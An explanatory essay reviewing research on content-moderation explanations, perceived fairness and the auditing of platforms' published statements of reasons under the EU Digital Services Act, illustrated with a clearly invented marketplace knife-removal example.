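Jhaver and colleagues found that people who had read the community's rules before posting rated their removals as less fair ($\beta = -0.314$), although the paper's abstract reports the opposite. The researchers suggest that some rules are too subjective to follow, and some users complained that moderators had removed posts that complied. A knife seller who had read version 7 would be in the same position, and would understand the removal well but rightly rate it as less fair.

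The survey measured what people expected to do, while a companion paper, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), examined users' actual behavior. According to the abstract, as reproduced in a forum post titled *Transparency in moderation really matters*, the researchers used 32 million Reddit posts to link explanations to users' later submissions and removals. They found that explanations often teach users about a community's norms.

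*Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) also cites earlier research in which explanations made users less likely to break rules again. According to the UF Warrington College of Business, Liangfei Qiu and a co-author studied about 10,000 users in 40 communities and found fewer violations and higher-quality posts after a removal. Both effects were stronger when users got explanations. This association may not be causal, since moderators may save their explanations for users who seem willing to learn.

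A randomised trial would give stronger evidence of how explanations affect users, but it is harder to run when the explanations are public. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) reports that seeing an explanation addressed to somebody else also changes how people behave. If half the users in a community received public explanations, the other half would read them too. Researchers would have to randomise whole communities or send the explanations privately.

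### Who sends the message, for what, and in which words

The 2019 survey compared human and bot senders, but not kinds of violation or styles of wording. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined sender, violation and wording in 11.8 million Reddit removal explanations from January 2021 to December 2025. They used account names to sort senders into bots, shared moderator-team accounts and personal accounts. They identified the reason for each removal from keywords and measured the wording with text-analysis software.

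They then estimated how likely it was that each user had reacted in one of three ways. Self-censorship means that the user posted far less afterward. If $x = \log\left(\frac{N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}} + 1}\right)$ compares the number of posts in equal periods before and after the removal, the estimated probability is:

$$P(\text{self-censorship}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.443(x + 1.846)}}$$

A user who drops from ten posts to five gets a probability of about 18%, and one who drops from ten to one gets about 69%. Resistance means that moderators keep removing an unusually high share of the user's posts. Compliance is what remains:

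$$P(\text{compliance}) = (1 - P(\text{self-censorship}))(1 - P(\text{resistance}))$$

Users messaged by a bot had the highest compliance, 4.5 percentage points above those messaged by a personal account and 7.8 points above those messaged by a team account. Their self-censorship was also lower, by 7.2 and 8.5 points respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally, and that a team account makes users feel they can't appeal.

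The bots also had easier cases. By the paper's counts, 82% of bot explanations concerned formatting or account problems, such as an account that was too new, compared with 32% of explanations from personal accounts. A user with a new account can wait and post again, which counts as compliance. The mix of categories can't explain all of the bots' advantage, because it appeared within every category of violation, but bots may still have handled the clearest cases within each one.

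**The violation.** Compliance averaged 87.8% after formatting violations and 76.5% after harmful or illegal content. Self-censorship rose from 8.1% to 14.5%.

Across all violations, longer messages were associated with more resistance (coefficient 0.271), while causal reasoning (-0.226), a warm tone (-0.190) and positive framing (-0.443) were associated with less. These associations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They are compatible with using a short notice that gives a specific reason, although the study did not test such a notice directly.

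The researchers also tested whether the same wording works differently for different violations. For each of 32 measures of language and three outcomes, they compared five kinds of violation with account problems, which made 480 tests. With a 5% significance threshold and no real effects, about 24 would look significant by chance. They therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they accept, at 5%, which left only 33 significant results.

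The table gives some of the remaining associations. Each number is the slope between a feature of the wording and resistance, so a positive number means the feature is associated with more resistance.

| Feature of the wording | Account problems | Other violations |
|---|---|---|
| Length and elaboration | 0.19 | 0.80 for low-quality content; 0.90 for harmful or illegal content |
| Numbers and references to the community | 0.34 | 1.14 for harmful or illegal content |
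| Logical connectives | 0.34 | -0.22 for formatting |
| Direct, positive address ("you") | 0.31 | 0.71 for harmful or illegal content |
| Helpful tone with exclamation marks | -0.32 | -1.05 for harmful or illegal content |

Messages that used connectives to give reasons were associated with less resistance when the violation was a formatting mistake, which has a clear rule and an obvious correction. The knife rule is more like a formatting rule than a ban on harassment, so a step-by-step reason may suit it.

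The slopes are better evidence of direction than of practical size. The paper describes its regressions as linear in one place and logistic in another, and a slope of 0.80 would mean something different in each case. All five rows concern resistance, and the typical user in every group showed almost none. With millions of cases, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The researchers also acknowledge that the study is observational.

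A more basic problem is that the study does not separate correct removals from wrong ones. Suppose the knife seller relists the chef's knife, as version 7 allows, and the outdated model removes it again. The study's measures would count the relisting as resistance. If the seller switched to 14 cm blades instead, the measures would count the switch as compliance, even though the marketplace had led an honest seller to drop a permitted product. An operator should treat compliance as a success only when it has checked that the original decision was right.

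### Help with writing reports and appeals

The quality of appeals has had less attention, but an experiment on a related task offers a way to measure it. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act lets people report illegal content and requires platforms to make it easy for them to give a sufficiently substantiated explanation. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested whether a language model could help. Their 450 participants, all living in Germany, read a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law. They had to choose the legal provision and write their reasons. The researchers assigned 150 people to each of three conditions:

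- no AI help;
- a single suggested provision with a short rationale;
- arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

In both AI conditions, the help was correct for one illegal post and misleading for the other. When it was misleading, 74% of people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision, compared with 46% of those who saw one suggestion. The advantage was largest when the AI favoured a plausible but wrong provision closely related to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred.

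When the AI was right, accuracy was 82.0% with the arguments and 86.7% with the single suggestion. The difference was not significant, but the researchers could not establish equivalence either. The median decision took 236 seconds with the arguments and 204 seconds with the suggestion.

Two trained raters then scored the written reasons from 1 to 5 on how many legal elements they covered, how accurate and proportionate they were, how deep the reasoning was, and how good they were overall. None of the four scores differed reliably between the conditions. The largest difference in coverage was 0.14 points, between the conditions with two-sided arguments and with no help ($p = 0.216$). These results do not show that a single suggestion can make reasons worse, although the paper's abstract says it can.

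The form may have hidden a benefit of the AI help, because it made everybody mark the elements of the offence and supply evidence from the post, so even people without AI help had considerable guidance. Better choices of provision also did not lead to milder actions. When the AI favoured an overly broad provision, 91.7% of people who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance. The experiment excluded people who reported harmless posts, so it provides little evidence about false accusations.

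The finding about choices probably applies to appeals too. An assistant that told the knife seller "your best ground is a wrong measurement" could lead the seller to dispute a length that is correct. An assistant that gave the case for and against each ground, including that the wrong version of the rules was used or that an exemption applies, would give the seller a reason to check the current rules. The extra half minute would matter little to somebody who has lost a listing.

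The finding about writing suggests that an assistant should check the draft for gaps. It could display the question "Which version of the rule are you relying on?" or offer to attach the dated text. Sekwenz and colleagues propose such prompts, which resemble the structured appeal form that Vaccaro and colleagues suggested. There is no evidence yet that either proposal leads to more successful appeals. Sellers also differ from the people in this experiment because they know their own product and want a particular result.

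The scoring needs some changes for appeals. A seller can make a complete case by writing "Version 7 was in force on 5 October and exempts kitchen knives", but a rater might mark this down for shallow reasoning. A long, fluent appeal about the seller's twelve years of good reviews might score higher on depth without mentioning the exemption. Raters should therefore first record whether the appeal states a ground that would change the decision and whether it points to evidence. The operator can also give the appeals to reviewers who don't know about version 7 and count how many reverse the removal.

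### Fines and other public decisions

Fines make later behaviour even harder to interpret. A driver who pays an automated €30 parking fine may accept that it was correct, or may have decided that an appeal would take more time than €30 is worth. Counting payment as acceptance would confuse the two, so a study would need to ask people why they paid and check a sample of the fines for errors.

Research on automated public decisions has also measured how fair people find them. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study that compared how people reacted to decisions made by automated systems and by humans. Explanations significantly narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between the two. The paper concludes from this that AI systems in public use need understandable explanations that fit the context.

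For an agency that issues fines, this is encouraging only if the automated fines are as accurate as the ones its officers issue. A clear notice might have made the Australian welfare cancellations seem fairer, but they would still have been unlawful.

The wider evidence on how explanations affect perceived fairness is mixed. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of experiments, includes one on news recommendations in which explanations raised perceived fairness and another in which the degree of transparency made no significant difference. Perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people see that a system distributed something unevenly, so a lower rating in those cases was a sign that the explanation had worked.

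### Reasons that carry no information

A notice can look like an explanation without informing the reader. For example, "We removed your listing because it did not meet our requirements" only repeats that the marketplace removed the listing. If such a notice raises people's satisfaction as much as a real reason does, their satisfaction isn't evidence that the real reason is any good.

Many actual explanations are nearly empty. In the Reddit survey, 36% of the people who had received an explanation said it gave them no new information. They rated their removals as less fair than did people who said they had learned something, so fairness ratings depend to some extent on content. But the survey did not include a deliberately empty explanation, and people judged for themselves whether they had learned anything.

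Ratings of the explanation itself may be less sensitive. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports an experiment on hiring decisions in which an AI system gave a reason based on the applicant's experience, a discriminatory reason, or no reason. People rated the systems that gave reasons as more explainable, whether or not the reason was discriminatory, but they rated the discriminatory decisions as less fair. An explanation that revealed discrimination would therefore have scored well on a question such as "Did the system explain its decision?"

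The review of fairness experiments describes a similar difference between styles of explanation. Comparisons with similar cases and statements of what would have changed the outcome were better at exposing unequal treatment. Lists of all the inputs and their influence made people more confident that they understood the model, and they then rated it as fairer. An operator that chose the style with the highest fairness ratings would therefore have chosen the one less likely to reveal unequal treatment.

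An operator can test for this by including an empty reason as a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. Suppose the marketplace compares three notices. The results in this example are all invented.

| Notice | Fairness, out of 5 | Named the rule and the fact | Contested a wrong removal | Contested a right removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Violates our weapons policy" | 2.1 | 4% | 40% | 37% |
| "Removed because it did not meet our requirements after careful review" | 2.9 | 3% | 28% | 26% |
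| Clause, version, blade length and a link to the rule in force | 2.7 | 81% | 72% | 24% |

Sellers rate the empty notice fairest, but it leaves them unable to tell right removals from wrong ones and reduces appeals against wrong removals by 12 points. The full notice gets a slightly lower fairness rating, partly because it shows some sellers that the marketplace has made a mistake. A trial with only the first two notices would have led the marketplace to adopt the empty notice, which is the worst of the three.

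### Whether perceived fairness matters in itself

One reply is that perceived fairness matters in itself. People have an interest in being treated with respect, and a curt or confusing notice can wrong them even if the decision is correct. Cai and colleagues also warn that users who see moderation as unjust may stop following the rules or try to punish offenders themselves. Abiri cites research in which giving people reasons made them more willing to accept unfavourable decisions.

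This reply is convincing when the decision is correct. The seller of the 20 cm hunting knife has no good grounds for appeal, so a long dispute would only waste both sides' time. A notice that leaves the seller feeling fairly treated does some good, even if nothing else changes.

It is much weaker for wrong decisions. If a polite notice persuades the chef's knife seller that a wrongful removal was fair, the seller loses the listing and has no motive to try to get it back, so readier acceptance is part of the harm. The interest in respect doesn't support such a notice either, because respecting the seller includes giving them what they need to object.

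An operator can account for both points by reporting fairness ratings separately for right and wrong decisions. Higher ratings for right decisions count in a notice's favour if people still understand it. If ratings also rise for wrong decisions, the operator should check whether fewer of the people who received them are appealing, and reject the notice if so, however much people like it.

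## Auditing published reasons from outside

A marketplace can test its notices on its own sellers and reviewers. Regulators and researchers outside the company usually have to start from the reasons it publishes. These can be incomplete, vague or false, and even full and honest reasons can describe a wrong decision. Each fault calls for a different check, so Brandes separates four properties of a decision record:

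- **Conformance:** the record has the required fields, they are filled, and they do not contradict each other.
- **Adequacy:** the answers are specific enough for a reader to use.
- **Fidelity:** the record's account of the decision is true.
- **Merits:** the decision was right.

The invented records below, all for removals on 5 October, differ in which properties they have.

| Invented record | Conformance | Adequacy | Fidelity | Merits |
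|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chef's knife; every text field reads "removed under our weapons policy" | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Chef's knife; full record citing version 6, which the model applied | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Chef's knife; full record citing version 7, which the software copied from the policy page | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Hunting knife; full record citing version 7, which the model applied | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

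### Why software settles only conformance

All four invented records pass for conformance, so a program that checks only conformance could not tell them apart. Brandes wrote four automatic conformance checks. They test a record's structure, the fields required for its type of decision, whether any answers are blank, and nine relations between fields. For example, no evidence may be dated after the decision.

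Brandes then planted one fault in each of 164 copies of invented records. The structural check caught all 51 copies that lacked a required part and none of the other 113. The four checks together caught every fault, but Brandes designed both the checks and the faults, so the result does not show how well the checks would work on real records.

A person has to judge whether a published reason is adequate, but a program can help by comparing many records and flagging likely stock phrases. A sentence that appears in thousands of unrelated decisions probably doesn't describe any of them. A language model can also grade the reasons, but someone then has to check the grades.

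No program can establish fidelity from the record alone. Suppose two removals have identical records, each stating that a moderator reviewed the case. A moderator did review the first, but in the second the software filled in the field automatically. A program that reads only the records must return the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them. This is why the record in which Brandes changed a divided decision to a unanimous one passed all his checks.

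A program written for one rule can sometimes check the merits, as the date check on version 6 does, but it needs the official rulebook, which is also outside the record.

### The EU's public database

The European Commission launched the DSA Transparency Database in September 2023. Online platforms send it their statements of reasons, with personal data removed, and anyone can search or download them. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026. Each entry describes the restriction, its ground, the dates and any use of automation, with some free text. An outsider can check the conformance and adequacy of an entry and look for signs that it is false, but cannot judge the merits because the entry does not contain the removed post or listing.

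Brandes compared the database's 35 fields with his ten questions for decision records. The fields fully cover four questions: who decided, on what material, under which rule, and with what result. They partly cover two: what somebody asserted and what the decision does not establish. They do not cover the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, and how to challenge it.

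These grades depend on the grader's standards. Brandes changed three grades during the study, each time in the database's favour. This moved the totals from two full answers, three partial and five missing to four full, two partial and four missing.

Even when a field exists, platforms may not use it properly, so Brandes examined real statements. He randomly ordered the 396 platforms listed in the database's filter and took the first statement listed for 2 November 2026 from each platform that had one, until he had 25. Because of errors in the database, he had to take two of them from later dates.

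In 18 of the 25 statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Fifteen of these restated the ground or category, described the process or named no rule, and three named a narrower rule without identifying what in the item broke it. The other seven gave some reason, such as a "Photo Quality Issue". A stricter reading counts only a statement of fact about the particular item, and 24 of the 25 lacked one. The exception concerned a browser extension that requested two named permissions it did not use.

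A language model coded the statements under written rules, a separate language-model agent reviewed the coding, and Brandes checked all the grades. No second person coded the statements independently. The stricter reading arose after the first 13 statements, so Brandes treats the figure of 18 as the main result.

The sample is also small. If the 25 platforms count as a random sample, 18 out of 25 is compatible with a true share of roughly 52% to 86%. That range is for the share of platforms, not of decisions, because each platform contributed one statement, whether it was a national marketplace or a service with millions of removals.

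Some entries would pass a check for blank fields but still be useless or untrue. One platform filled the required facts field with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another explained that it did not know the content's date and had entered the decision date so that it could upload the statement.

Brandes did not examine the notices these platforms sent to users, so the database can't show whether users received the appeal routes missing from it. Some notices may also have given better reasons than the public entries.

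### Comparing the database with platforms' own reports

Platforms also publish transparency reports, which give totals for a period instead of individual decisions. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, distinguish three comparisons an auditor can make: between figures in the same report, between different sources, and between reporting periods.

Instagram's first report under the Act gave a total of 76.3 million content removals, but the listed categories added up to only 4.9 million. The total included "other violations", which the report did not break down. The second report listed spam separately, and it made up 29.6 million of the 37.0 million removals, so spam may account for much of the earlier gap. An inconsistency like this doesn't prove misreporting, but an auditor can ask the platform to explain it.

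The Commission introduced a common template for the reports in July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports in this format with the 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms had sent to the database for the second half of 2025. The two columns of the table, which should in principle match, give the number of actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms.

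| Platform | Database | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
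| X | None | 20.87 million |

YouTube's report contained almost 180 times as many of these actions as its database entries. For actions that followed legal notices from users, Snapchat had 1,755,538 in the database but 2,961 in its report. Snapchat may have counted ordinary user complaints as legal notices in one source but not the other, though the data aren't enough to confirm this.

The sources also disagreed about automation, which Article 17 requires platforms to disclose. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as free of automation, yet it had acted on practically all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. If the notices to users carry the same information, some users will wrongly believe that a person handled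 their case.

Because significance tests reveal little with so many records, Trujillo and colleagues measured the size of each difference in the share of automated actions with Cohen's $h$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares in the two sources, then:

$$h = \left|2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right|$$

The value of $h$ runs from 0, when the shares are equal, to $\pi$, when one is 0% and the other 100%. For YouTube's advertisements, $h$ was 1.5, even though the two sources' counts of actions differed by less than 2%. An auditor who compared only the counts would have missed the disagreement about automation.

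Some entries also arrived late. The median delay between a decision and its submission was 30.9 days at X and 17.6 days at TikTok, but close to zero at LinkedIn and Snapchat. An auditor who sampled October's decisions at the start of November would miss many that X and TikTok had not yet submitted.

Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two sources cannot show which is right. The platform writes both, and its teams may define "automated" or count actions differently. The comparison also cannot reveal actions that the platform leaves out of both.

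The platforms' accuracy figures need similar care. Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated moderation but only 52% recall, meaning the system found about half of the violations. Both figures can be true if violations are rare, because a system that correctly passes millions of harmless posts will be accurate overall even if it misses many harmful ones.

### Searching for the effects of an election

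The database should also let outsiders check whether a platform did what it claims. In risk assessment reports released between August 2024 and January 2025, large platforms said they had taken special measures for the European Parliament elections of June 2024, such as closer monitoring. Tessa and colleagues looked for signs of these measures in 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024. They examined the number of actions each day, the delay between a post and its removal, and unusual peaks.

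The researchers found no meaningful change around the elections at seven of the eight platforms. The exception was LinkedIn, which on 11 September removed many comments from mid-July for election misinformation. They could identify this action because LinkedIn had used the database's specific category for harm to elections. TikTok suspended accounts in bulk on 10 May, but its entries were too general to show whether the suspensions were related to the vote.

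The lack of a visible change does not prove that the platforms' claims were false, because some measures, such as slowing the spread of a rumour before anyone breaks a rule, would not produce statements of reasons. The researchers also matched some changes in activity to news events, including a worldwide computer failure on 19 July. Those links are weak, because almost any date in 2024 coincides with some major event.

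Poor entries limited the analysis further. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn left every optional field empty, while the other four platforms filled a few of them in a small share of cases. The platforms' average use of one catch-all category fell only from 42.7% to 41.0% after the database's first months. On one day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 entries, about 0.1% of its total that day, in which the removal was dated before the post. An auditor who filtered for unusual delays could still get a sample full of these entries.

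### Walking through the live screens

The database does not show what users see on their screens. Auditors can examine this with an expert walk-through, in which specialists work through a particular task in an interface step by step and identify where people would get stuck. Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin (2025), in *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user*, applied a version of this method to the screens on which Facebook and TikTok users report illegal content.

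The researchers mapped the screens as they appeared in May 2024. The maps showed the text a user had to read and the information they had to provide at each step, and used different colours for the platform's own rules and the law. In 12 interviews, staff from regulators and from organisations that report content or represent users thought aloud as they studied the maps.

The experts expected users to need more clicks to report something as illegal than as a breach of the platform's terms. They also found that legal and contractual categories overlapped, and suspected that warnings about legal consequences would discourage people. Facebook had separate versions of its form for France, Germany and Austria, and a fourth for the rest of the EU. None of the participants, including the regulators, had known this. An auditor who checks the screens in one country could therefore miss a fault in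 another.

No ordinary users took part, so the study records what experts think would confuse people. The researchers also designed the maps to highlight certain legal problems, which may have influenced what participants noticed.

The method for auditing reporting screens would also suit explanation displays. For the invented knife removal, the expert could try to find the version of rule 4.2 in force on 5 October and attach it to an appeal. The auditor would count the screens between the notice and the dated rule, and check whether the appeal form accepts the file. If sellers supplied copies of their real notices, the auditor could also see what the public database leaves out.

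### An audit in five steps

The audits of the database did not re-decide any removals, and the database does not contain the content needed to do so. The procedure below adds that step to the audits' methods. All the marketplace figures are invented.

1. **Sample.** The auditor defines a period and a type of decision, writes the scoring rules, and only then draws cases at random. A sample from the public database cannot include decisions that the platform never submitted. The auditor should therefore also collect notices from users and ask the platform to identify the entry for each one. Random samples can easily miss rare faults. If 0.5% of removals rest on an outdated rule, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 200 contains none of them ($0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$). A separate sample from the days after each rule change would be more likely to catch them.

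2. **Score.** Software checks conformance, and two people independently grade adequacy. The auditor reports how often they agreed. If the result depends heavily on how strictly they read the rules, as in Brandes's study, the auditor should give both figures.

3. **Compare with a second source.** To check fidelity, the auditor needs evidence that did not come from the record itself. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, propose using platform data that regulators and approved researchers can request under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. In their design, AI tools classify the moderated content, and the auditor reconstructs the statement each case should have had and compares it with the published one. Nobody has tested this yet, and the classifier could be wrong, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look before it counts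 as an error. In the knife case, the stored prompt would be better evidence because it contains the version the model received. Getting such data may take time, since researchers have found platforms' responses to requests slow and vague.

4. **Re-decide a subsample.** Two reviewers judge each case separately, using the original content and the rules in force on the day. They should not see the platform's decision or reasons first. The auditor can mix in listings that the marketplace left up, so that reviewers don't assume every item was removed. If they still disagree after discussion, the auditor should report the case as unresolved instead of forcing an answer. Because the audited sample contains only removals, this step measures wrongful removals and not the violations that the marketplace missed.

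5. **Publish the error rates.** Each property needs its own rate, with the number of cases checked and the uncertainty.

| Property | Cases checked | Failures | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | 400 | 8 | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| Adequacy | 400 | 240 | 60% | 55% to 65% |
| Fidelity | 200 | 30 | 15% | 11% to 21% |
| Merits | 100 | 12 | 12% | 7% to 20% |

If the invented marketplace published only the first row, it could claim that 98% of its statements were in order. The second row shows that it needs to rewrite its notices. The fourth shows that about one removal in eight was wrong, which better notices alone would not fix. The auditor should also release the scoring rules and the individual grades, as Brandes did, so that the marketplace and other researchers can dispute them case by case.
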